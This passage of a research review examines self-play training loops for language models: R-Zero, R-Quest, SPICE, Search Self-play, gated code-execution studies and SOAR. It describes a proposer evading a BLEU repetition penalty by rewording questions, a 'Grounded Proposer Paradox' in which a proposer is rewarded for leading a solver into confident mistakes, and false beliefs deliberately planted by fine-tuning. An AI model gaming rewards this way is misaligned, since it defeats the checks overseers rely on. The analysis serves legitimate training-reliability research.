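R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions by BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share. A proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording a question. "Find the sum of the first 20 terms of 3, 7, 11, ..." has few words in common with "A theatre has 3 seats in its first row and 4 more in each row after that. How many seats are in its 20 rows?" Both questions require the same calculation, and the answer to both is 820.

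In a sample of 200 fifth-round training questions, Li and colleagues found that the three most common types of question made up 59.5%. Clustering by BLEU split the largest type into 22 clusters. Each question's penalty equals its cluster's share of the batch, so splitting a type lowers the penalty. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its questions loses 0.30 when the whole type falls into one cluster, but about 0.014 when it is spread evenly over 22.

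The penalty did little to stop the proposer from repeating itself. The five largest types grew from 17.0% of the training questions in the first round to 69.0% in the fifth.

### R-Quest: teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds a check for each fault. Before self-play starts, the solver trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled valid or invalid. The solver receives a reward of 1 for answering a valid question correctly or rejecting an invalid one, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid one.

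During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times. If more than half of the attempts reject it, the proposer's reward is negative. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. If any of the eight is the same exercise in different words, the proposer's reward is zero. The chance of passing this comparison is about 66% for a question whose type makes up 5% of the batch and about 17% for one whose type makes up 20%. The labels still come from a majority vote.

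After ten rounds, the two methods had these results:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions among those the proposer writes | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Majority labels that are right, on valid questions only | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Invalid test questions that the solver rejects | at most 26.14% | 86.36% |
| Average mathematics score | 34.60 | 51.92 |

R-Zero's score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and ended more than 11 points below the untrained model's. By the end, only about one in a hundred of its new questions was both valid and correctly labelled, compared with about half of R-Quest's. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in all ten of its rounds.

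The validity check did more to prevent the collapse than the comparison of question types. Removing the check made the score fall sharply in the later rounds, while removing the comparison led to a slower decline that left the score above the untrained model's. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

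R-Quest still depends on outside help, since GPT-5.6-Sol labels the initial questions. The same model also judged whether the questions were valid at the end, so any mistakes it makes consistently would favour R-Quest. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives R-Zero's proposer some human-written examples to work from.

The solver also rejects many valid questions. Li and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 72.93% in the tenth round, which is the average of the share of invalid questions it rejects and the share of valid ones it accepts. Since it rejects 86.36% of the invalid ones, it must accept only about 59.5% of the valid ones. These figures are for a single attempt, and a vote of nine attempts may do better. But if the solver mistakes difficulty for a flaw, the loop will discard many of the valid questions that the solver finds hardest. The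 solver's instructions warn against this mistake, but Li and colleagues do not report how hard the wrongly rejected questions were.

### SPICE: a proposer that reads first

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, get their answers from documents instead of votes. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, then writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s over eight attempts:

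reward = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The reward is 1 if four of the eight attempts are right, 0.82 if two are, 0.37 if one is and 0.04 if none are. A question in the wrong format gets −0.1. Unlike in R-Zero, s measures agreement with an answer the solver did not help choose, so a mistake shared across attempts counts as a failure.

The table shows average scores on 11 sets of problems, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning:

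| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | OctoThinker, 3 billion | OctoThinker, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model that reads the documents | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did better than training on questions from a much larger model that read the same documents but did not adapt to the solver. Liu and colleagues also tested each role against an early version of the other. The early solver answered 55% of the early proposer's questions correctly but only 35% of the final proposer's. The final solver answered 85% of the early proposer's questions correctly.

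In a separate comparison on the smaller Qwen3 model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Mathematical web pages alone raised mathematics scores the most, general texts alone raised general reasoning the most, and a mixture gave the best overall average.

Liu and colleagues also tried other rewards for the proposer. R-Zero's reward gave 43.6, compared with 44.9 for their own. They list 40.7 for the Absolute Zero reward, but its scores on all 11 sets are identical to those of the complete Absolute Zero method, so the comparison may reflect the whole method, which trains on code, and not just its reward.

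### Search Self-play: answer first, question second

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer starts from a given answer, such as a person's name, searches a copy of Wikipedia for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. This is a planted task, but the answers come from public training sets rather than the proposer. Lu and colleagues took 50,000 of them, so the method relies on human-made data even though it needs no human-written questions.

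Planting the answer doesn't guarantee that the question leads to it. As a check, a model receives the question and everything the proposer found, and must answer without searching. The question goes to the solver only if this answer is right. The solver doesn't get the documents and has to search for itself.

The proposer earns a reward of 1 − s, and it gets the full 1 even when all five of the solver's attempts fail. Other systems give nothing in that case because the task might be impossible. Here another model has already answered the question, so the task is less likely to be impossible. The antagonist in PAIRED has a similar purpose, but the checking model here succeeds because it has more information.

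The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model across seven question sets rose from 22.3% to 48.7%. Accuracy for the version already trained to follow instructions rose from 41.5% to 49.5%, so much of the first gain may come from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 55.1% to 58.5%.

For the instruction-following 7-billion-parameter model, Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn:

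| Training | Simple questions | Questions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| No check with the documents | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Check with the proposer's documents | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Check with four unrelated documents added | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Check with seven unrelated documents added | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Without the check, the model gained almost nothing. The check includes unrelated documents to catch questions that make sense only alongside the documents the proposer found. For example, a proposer that has found five biographies can write the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The five biographies are enough to answer it, but a solver with all of Wikipedia cannot tell which five people the question is about. Adding other people's biographies to the check may change the answer, so the question may fail. Too many unrelated documents, however,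 make the checking model less reliable.

The solver's average accuracy was 49.5% when both roles trained, compared with 44.2% when the proposer was fixed. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon earned about 90% of the possible reward, then got worse on some of the test questions.

The share of questions that passed the check rose from near zero to about 50% during training. When Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 instead of 0 for each question that failed, it stopped producing valid questions almost entirely. The training method did not compare questions with one another, so the penalty discouraged whatever the proposer had just done without favouring anything better. SPICE has the same penalty but compares each question's reward with the average of its group.

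### More information, not more skill

In both systems the proposer and solver share weights, so without the document the proposer should answer its own questions about as well as the solver does. Whether the solver learns anything from such questions depends on how well it can make up for the missing information.

In Search Self-play, the solver can search for the facts it needs in the same copy of Wikipedia that the proposer used. A failed attempt therefore usually means that the solver searched badly, and it can learn to search better.

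The solver in SPICE has no search engine, and Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer to include everything the solver needs in the question. They show how the proposer's questions about one passage changed during training. Early on, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, which a solver can only answer from memory. Later it described an alien moon the size of ours, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked for the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away. This question tests reasoning, but the proposer could also have solved it without the passage.

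The reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a solver that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. By the formula above, the proposer gets about 0.68 on average, so it can get a good reward with questions about obscure facts that nobody could work out.

### When the proposer misreads its source

An answer that the proposer takes from a document can still be wrong. SPICE counts a question as valid if a program can read its format, so if the proposer copies the wrong number, that number becomes the reference answer. *WIST* (2026), a later method that draws on web pages, also uses fixed rules to reject malformed or unverifiable questions. Such rules can detect a missing answer more easily than a misread one.

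The eclipse question contains a small error of this sort. The reference answer is 149,600,000 km, the Sun's real distance as given in the passage, but the numbers in the question lead to about 149,708,000 km. The error is harmless in a multiple-choice question because the other options are much further from the correct value. If the proposer had asked for a numerical answer without options, a solver that calculated correctly would have been marked wrong, while one that recalled the Sun's distance would have earned the reward.

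Wrong answers from documents also affect training differently from wrong majority votes. When a majority label is wrong, it is still the solver's most common answer, so training always rewards some attempts that repeat the mistake. If a proposer misreads a number in a document at random, the solver rarely produces the same number, and the error mostly wastes attempts. Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because guesses match the wrong option about a quarter of the time and training reinforces them.

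Search Self-play catches many misreadings by requiring a second reading of the same documents to lead to the given answer. By default a larger model does this reading, so it is less likely to repeat the proposer's mistakes. But the check cannot detect errors in the documents themselves or other correct answers that the documents don't mention.

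## Controlled experiments that remove or corrupt the check

In R-Zero, the share of invalid questions rose while the solver's scores fell. The invalid questions may have harmed the solver, or a failing model may have written worse questions, and training records alone can't show which. Two studies from 2026 ran similar loops many times and changed specific parts between runs. Pu and colleagues removed the data gate and swapped the rewards. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, gave a model a known error and varied the source of the reference answers.

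### Seven versions of one loop

Both studies use Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pu and colleagues gave their solver Absolute Zero's deduction task, predicting what a Python program prints, and varied three settings:

- **Data gate.** When on, it keeps out programs that crash or give unstable outputs. When off, every proposal that the system can parse gets in.
- **Solver's reward.** This is either 1 for matching Python's output or the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appears in 12 attempts earns 0.75 whether or not it is right.
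- **Proposer's reward.** This is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate over eight further attempts. The reference answer is either Python's output or the output that the proposer claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language to test whether quirks of Python explained the results. The model had never seen this language, which has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. For example, ADD(MAX(x, y), 3) gives 8 when x is 2 and y is 5.

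The runs lasted up to 700 training steps. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems:

| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
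| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it lost almost all its accuracy. The runs without the gate also got worse at two skills they were not trained on, working out a program's input and writing code. Two runs had identical rewards, based on agreement and the proposer's own claims, and differed only in the gate. The run with the gate reached 67%, and the other reached 0.7%. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the gate must have caused most of it.

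The results in the artificial language are more mixed. Each score comes from 150 expressions, so its typical error is about 4 points, and the falls to 38% and 18% are well outside that. The gated runs' gains of 7 to 10 points are less certain, and the two ungated runs with true outputs stayed close to their starting scores. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward can make up for a missing gate therefore holds only for Python. In a language that cannot produce an ambiguous output, a solver rewarded for true answers did not collapse without a gate.

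### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. In the ungated Python runs with this reward, agreement approached 100% within about 200 steps while accuracy fell to almost zero. All 16 attempts then earned the same reward, so GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, could not correct the solver.

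This is why Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible, though they report no run in which they restored the gate afterwards. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a related result for a simplified model of training on a single problem. With too little exploration, the solver almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the attempts, but it can't displace a wrong answer that is already the most common.

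Surprisingly, the agreement reward worked nearly as well as true outputs when the gate was on. A likely reason comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), which compared the weight updates that five models would get from majority labels and from true answers. The two updates often differed for a single problem but pointed in the same direction over a large batch. Updates from wrong majority labels pointed in unrelated directions on different problems and largely cancelled out, while updates from right ones shared a common direction.

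Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all problems, based on response length, destroyed it. By this account, a solver can learn from agreement as long as most tasks are sound and its mistakes are scattered, but not if the tasks reward one bad habit everywhere, such as giving a stock reply.

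The ungated runs that rewarded the solver for true outputs collapsed differently. Their proposers wrote programs whose output depended on the order in which Python stores a set, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. Pu and colleagues conclude that the true-output reward became uninformative. An uninformative reward would explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why it lost nearly all of its initial accuracy. The solver may have learned some reply that the system happened to accept for faulty programs.

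The proposer's reward probably made the collapse worse. As Pu and colleagues write the formula, it lacks the usual exception for tasks that the solver always fails, so a program with an unpredictable output could earn the proposer the full reward. Their experiment does not show whether the exception would have slowed the collapse.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Access to true answers might be expected to help a self-play loop, even if only the proposer has it. In the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, it did the opposite: the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used Python's outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. An invented task shows how the rewards can produce it:

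1. The proposer writes a program that puts the letters of "banana" into a set and joins them into a word. The set contains a, b and n, and Python may list them in any of six orders, depending on the session. A strict gate that compared two sessions would usually reject the program. Without a gate, it enters the training set.
2. The solver makes 16 attempts. It answers "ban" six times, "abn" four times, "bna" three times, "nab" twice and "banana" once. The rewards run from 0.375 for "ban" down to 0.0625 for "banana", with an average of about 0.258.
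3. Only "ban" earns more than the average, so training makes it more likely. After enough similar updates, all 16 attempts give "ban" and earn 1.
4. When the system ran the program, Python happened to print "nab". If one of eight attempts matches this, a proposer with access to the true output earns 0.875. Once the solver always answers "ban", the proposer earns 1, so training encourages it to write more tasks like this.
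5. A proposer without that access has the same weights as the solver, so it may well have claimed "ban" itself. As the solver settles on "ban", this proposer's reward falls to 0, and training steers it towards other tasks.

The true output thus rewards the proposer for leading the solver into confident mistakes, and nothing in the solver's own reward corrects them.

Pu and colleagues explain the paradox differently, arguing that a proposer with true outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver can most easily reach agreement. But clean programs can't be harmful by themselves, because the gated run with the same two rewards trained only on clean programs and reached 67%.

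The evidence for the paradox is also weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox rests on a difference in how fast they fell, with only one run per condition. In the artificial language, the run with true outputs ended at 38% and the run with the proposer's claims ended at 18%.

### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues then tested gates that let through a fixed share of failed programs. These runs used agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer. The solver reached 67.4% on held-out output prediction with no leak and 66.8% with a 5% leak, but in the 5% run the gap between agreement and accuracy on its training tasks had grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

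The solver's average score over several kinds of problem did not show this failure. With the 40% leak, the average rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.9%, although the solver had lost nearly all its ability at the task it was training on.

Studies of faulty checkers on fixed tasks are more reassuring. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on 374 programming problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 point of the score from normal training, though the true loss could be larger given the uncertainty.

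Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because in self-play the bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback because the rewards also differed. Plesner and colleagues corrupted a reward based on real tests, while the leaking runs had no true reward.

The timing of a leak may matter too. Pu and colleagues trained one run with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that kept the strict gate. A 5% leak from the start did almost no harm. Either a later leak does more damage or runs vary a good deal by chance, and repeat runs would be needed to tell which.

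A strict gate did not keep the loop supplied with new tasks. In the run with the gate on and true outputs for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly until about step 440 by reusing old tasks, and then stalled. By the late stages of the strict run in the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

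A run of 700 steps also does not establish that an agreement reward is safe behind a gate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence first raise accuracy and later lower it, with the timing depending on the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that even the most stable of these rewards collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps on large training sets.

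### Planting a false belief

Pu and colleagues' gate tests whether a program has a stable output. Their tasks have no specification apart from the code, so the gate cannot test whether the program does what a specification asks. Chauhan and colleagues studied tasks in which the program may not match its specification. The proposer writes a one-sentence specification, a program to implement it, and an input. The solver sees only the specification and the input.

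Two misreadings were planted in the model by fine-tuning it on examples that contained them. The first was to read "at most n" as "below n". Asked how many of the prices 4, 7, 9 and 12 are at most 9, the altered model tends to answer 2 instead of 3. The second was to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that "the third smallest" is read as the fourth smallest.

Some examples were questions with worked answers, and others were specifications with matching programs. Strong planting used 500 examples of each kind for each misreading, and weak planting used 100. The model then misread "at most" in 92% of its test answers after strong planting and 75% after weak planting. It misread "k-th smallest" in at least 99% after either.

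In each round of self-play, the system made 3,000 requests for tasks, of which 30% were about the two phrases. The solver attempted each task eight times. The system kept tasks with one to seven correct attempts and fine-tuned the model on up to two of those attempts per task. "Correct" here means matching the reference answer, which came from one of two sources:

- the altered model's own program, or
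- a program that the original model, from before the planting, wrote for the same specification.

A control version left out the tasks about the two phrases. Chauhan and colleagues ran each version twice for each strength of planting. The table shows how often the model read "at most" correctly after three rounds, on 100 questions where the two readings give different answers:

| Source of the reference answers | Strong, run 1 | Strong, run 2 | Weak, run 1 | Weak, run 2 |
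|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Altered model's own program | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Control without these tasks | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Original model's program | 58% | 28% | 23% | 29% |

Running the altered model's programs never corrected it. Chauhan and colleagues checked 1,302 of its "at most" tasks from three rounds, and in every one the program counted only the values below the limit. Python ran these programs as written, so it returned wrong answers. Such programs would also pass Pu and colleagues' gate.

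Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup nearly guarantees this result, since the planting taught the model to write such programs. The original model is also an unusually good source of answers because the researchers knew it did not have the planted error about "at most".

Software testing has a similar problem with errors that nobody planted. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests language models wrote after seeing faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. But in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs, tests from other models let through more wrong repairs on average (18.7%) than tests from the model that wrote the repair (16.1%). The test writer's skill seemed to matter more than its independence.

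### Correct answers that the filter discards

Correct reference answers were not enough to fix the other misreading. In the first round of one strongly planted run, the original model's program gave the right answer to 395 of 428 "k-th smallest" tasks. But only one task on this topic passed the filter, because the altered model almost never gave the right answer in eight attempts.

The proposer could write these tasks, with correct answers attached, but could not solve them, and the solve-rate filter removed nearly all of them. Over six rounds, just 73 tasks on the topic entered training, including four with the wrong answer, and the share of test answers with the misreading fell only from 100% to 96%. A looser filter would not have helped by itself, since this method trains only on the solver's own correct attempts. Chauhan and colleagues suggest more attempts, hints or a demonstration from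 a teacher, but tested none of these.

"At most" was easier to correct because the altered model still sometimes read it correctly. In the same run, the number of corrective tasks that passed the filter rose from 9 in the first round to 38, 76 and then 114. Accuracy reached 58% after three rounds and 88% after six. Early successes seem to have let more corrective tasks through, which is how repeated rounds are supposed to bring hard tasks within reach. But the counts did not predict how fast a run would improve, since this run began with the fewest corrective tasks of the four and improved the fastest.

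In one later run, the "k-th smallest" misreading started to become less common after training on only eight tasks about it, two of which had the wrong answer, and it eventually fell to 61%. Chauhan and colleagues do not know why, but a false belief can apparently also shift through training on other tasks.

### Errors that running the program can correct

Planted errors are artificial, so Chauhan and colleagues also studied two errors that the unaltered model makes about Python. Python rounds a number that ends in .5 to the nearest even whole number, so 54.5 becomes 54. The model rounded such numbers away from zero in 61% of its answers to test questions where doing so is wrong. It also often mishandled division with negative numbers.

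In this half of the study the task is the program itself, so running it gives the right answer by definition. The table shows how often the model still made the rounding error after three rounds:

| Reference answers | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python's output | 4% | 4% |
| Proposer's claim, kept only if Python agrees | 16% | 19% |
| Proposer's claim, unchecked | 67% | 42% |
| Python's output, without tasks that expose either error | 37% | 56% |

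The second row works like a data gate, since Python only rejects tasks whose claimed answer is wrong and does not supply an answer. This alone removed most of the error, even though the check initially rejected 63% of the tasks that exposed one of the two errors.

### A new wrong rule in place of the old one

A correction can look more complete than it is when it is tested only on questions that expose the old error. Chauhan and colleagues also tested "at most" on 50 lists that did not contain the limit, where "at most" and "below" give the same count. After training on the original model's answers, the model began to count too many values. In one case, it included 17 in a list of prices that are at most 16.

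Before self-play, the model overcounted in 1% to 7% of its answers to these questions. After three rounds, it overcounted in 18% to 38% across the four runs. In the run that reached 88% accuracy on lists containing the limit, the model's single most likely answers for the other lists fell from 37 correct out of 50 to 23.

The training tasks didn't rule this mistake out. Only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list that didn't contain the limit. On nearly all the others, a model could get the right answer by counting up to either the limit or the nearest listed value at or above it, because the two are the same when the limit is in the list.

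The filter also judged attempts only by their final answer. In 11% of the training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyse, the reasoning included a value above the limit and still reached the right total. The planting may also have contributed, since all its examples put the limit in the list. But a similar rule appeared without planting. After learning how Python handles remainders with negative numbers, the model sometimes also applied the correction to exact divisions, and gave 9 as the remainder of −90 divided by 9.

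Chauhan and colleagues tried to get the missing tasks by asking the proposer for lists that left out the limit. In the 2,061 tasks they could check, the proposer never wrote such a list. It often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". This makes the misreading correct, so a program that follows the specification agrees with it. The unaltered model left out the limit in 27% of its tasks on these topics, but it also often rewrote the specification. A program could have caught this by looking for the limit in each list. The remedy remains untested because no suitable tasks entered training.

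### Which safeguard matters most

Both studies suggest that checking the tasks and answers before training matters more than adjusting the reward, provided that the check does not share the model's errors. Their conclusions about whether running code is such a check differ less than they may seem to. Running code can show what a program prints, which was the whole question in Pu and colleagues' tasks and in the rounding experiment. When the question is in words, someone also has to check that the program answers it.

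Neither study shows whether these results hold for larger models. A stronger model would probably write fewer programs that crash or give unstable outputs, but it might still make the same mistake about a specification when proposing a task and when solving it. Results from Qwen models may also not apply to other model families. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while models from two other families improved little or got worse. Of the 46 training studies in their review, 44 used a Qwen model.

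Pu and colleagues see the main open problem as how to keep finding new tasks once almost no proposals qualify. Chauhan and colleagues leave open who should write the reference answers when nobody knows the model's errors in advance. Even their original model sometimes counted "the k-th smallest" from zero, and its reference answers were wrong for 5% to 34% of those tasks.

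## Experiments that reward the proposer for the solver's progress

In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, tasks with correct answers barely helped a solver that always failed them. A proposer could instead write easier tasks that prepare the solver for the hard ones. A model that cannot solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write exercises on the chain rule, and a solver that practises those might become able to solve the difficult problem. The proposer then doesn't have to write tasks beyond its own ability, but it does have to find easier ones that help the solver progress. The solve rate is a poor guide to which tasks will help, because two equally difficult tasks can teach quite different things.

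Two systems from 2026 reward the proposer for the solver's progress on a chosen set of problems. SOAR trains copies of the solver on the proposed tasks and measures how much they improve. CompassPlay estimates the improvement from the solver's gradients, without the extra training.

### SOAR's two training loops

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, started from problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed in 128 attempts out of 128. They found 719 of these in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 1,428 in HARP, a similar set. Half of each went into training and half into the final test. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, and each round of SOAR has an outer loop for the proposer and an inner loop for the solver:

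1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, in four batches of 64. Its prompt is the same every time and contains none of the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each batch for ten steps, which makes 16 short training runs.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems.
4. Every question in a batch earns the same reward, which is the four copies' average accuracy on those problems minus the accuracy of the solver they started from.
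5. The system discards the copies and updates the proposer.

If the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the system keeps a copy that trained on the best batch as the new solver, and the proposer then has to improve on that copy. One more correct answer out of 64 adds 1.6 points, so the threshold is less than one extra correct answer per copy. No run exceeded the threshold more than four times.

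In one run, the proposer's questions changed from word problems and basic formulas to short algebra and calculus problems. The proposer made this change without seeing any of the target problems.

### Gains over a difficulty reward

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new solvers on the hard problems together with 128 questions from different sources. They also tested the solvers on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which had played no part in training the proposers. The table shows the percentage of held-out hard problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts:

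| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| With questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With questions from SOAR's proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 or 11.1 |
| With human-written questions from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The two OlympiadBench scores for SOAR are for proposers trained on MATH and HARP, in that order. Training with SOAR's questions doubled the MATH score compared with training on the hard problems alone, and worked nearly as well as training with questions written by people.

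SOAR's lead over the difficulty reward is less certain. On MATH, scores varied between runs by about 4 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty reward. Only three proposers trained with the difficulty reward, and questions from one of them produced little or no progress on any of the three sets. That failure accounts for part of the gap, though avoiding such failures is also one of SOAR's advantages.

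The difficulty reward made the questions much more alike. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, the proposers rewarded for difficulty scored 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained proposer and 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's proposers.

Some students that trained on the untrained proposer's questions also did well, so the model could already write useful questions. SOAR made it write them more reliably but did not make it a better solver, since the trained proposer did no better than the original model on the hard problems.

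### Most of the proposer's answers were wrong

Nothing in SOAR checks the proposer's questions or answers. Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge them afterwards:

| Source of the questions | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's trained proposer | 70.0% | 36.5% |
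| Batches that SOAR kept during training | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Even among the well-posed questions in the batches that SOAR kept, only about half came with a correct answer. The proposer has to fit each question and its answer into 512 tokens, which leaves little room to work out the answer. Unless the proposer is given more attempts at these questions, it is impossible to tell how many it could have solved.

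Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer. Their comparison can't establish this, because the proposers that gave more correct answers also wrote much less varied questions. A direct test would correct the answers and leave the questions unchanged. The closest experiment in the R-Zero studies is evidence against their conclusion. When Li and colleagues had a stronger model repair the invalid questions in a training set, the solver's score rose by more than 3 points.

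Wrong answers may do limited harm if the solver never produces them, as with numbers misread from a document. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these "inactive labels" and use "active labels" for wrong answers that the solver sometimes gives.

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems with a known share of inactive labels. The inactive labels wasted some of the training, but the model's average mathematics score still rose from 24.8 to 44.5 with 10% of the labels wrong, and to 36.1 with half of them wrong.

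Wrong labels are more harmful when they match mistakes the model tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model only on wrong answers of this kind. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. When given several attempts per problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training. Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses from training on wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were right.

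SOAR differs from both experiments because it tests each batch before keeping it, by measuring the solver's accuracy on hard problems with known answers. A batch whose wrong answers taught the solver bad habits would tend to lower that accuracy, so the test works as a rough filter on whole batches. But a batch can pass even if only a third of its questions help, so the low share of correct answers doesn't show that the wrong ones helped.

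The solver also earns a small reward for presenting its final answer properly, even when the answer is wrong. This can't explain SOAR's advantage by itself, because training on the hard problems alone gives the same reward.

### New ability or better access

The original model could occasionally solve the hard problems. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and then a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new attempts. This is why the original model scored 7.5% on problems it had supposedly never solved.

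Training can raise such a score just by making rare solutions more common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts before training.

To look for new ability, researchers therefore compare models over many attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 0.5 points. When the researchers began by showing the models worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, the share rose by 9.8 points. Those solutions came from an outside teacher, which SOAR doesn't have.

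Sundaram and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts. The untrained model's score on MATH had nearly doubled with each doubling of attempts, from 2.0% at eight to 3.9% at 16 and 7.5% at 32. If this continued, the untrained model would reach SOAR's 19.1% within about 100 attempts. Much of SOAR's gain could therefore come from better access to solutions the model already had. On their project page, they similarly describe the method as a way to reach latent knowledge that normal methods cannot.

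Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, used a stricter definition of a hard problem. They kept 146 programming problems that their starting model, its saved versions from three ordinary training runs, and the published Absolute Zero model all failed to solve in 100 attempts. Their proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier version, which the solver must get right 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the easier task without looking at the target. The targets guide what the proposer writes, but its reward still depends on the solve rate and not on the targets.

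In one target problem, the solver must work out how far somebody in iron armour can walk around a grid of magnets without getting stuck. The proposer's easier version was to find the largest connected open area in a maze, which is a useful part of the problem. The proposer then made a harder version by adding diagonal connections, which have nothing to do with magnets. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that models often make problems harder by adding constraints like this.

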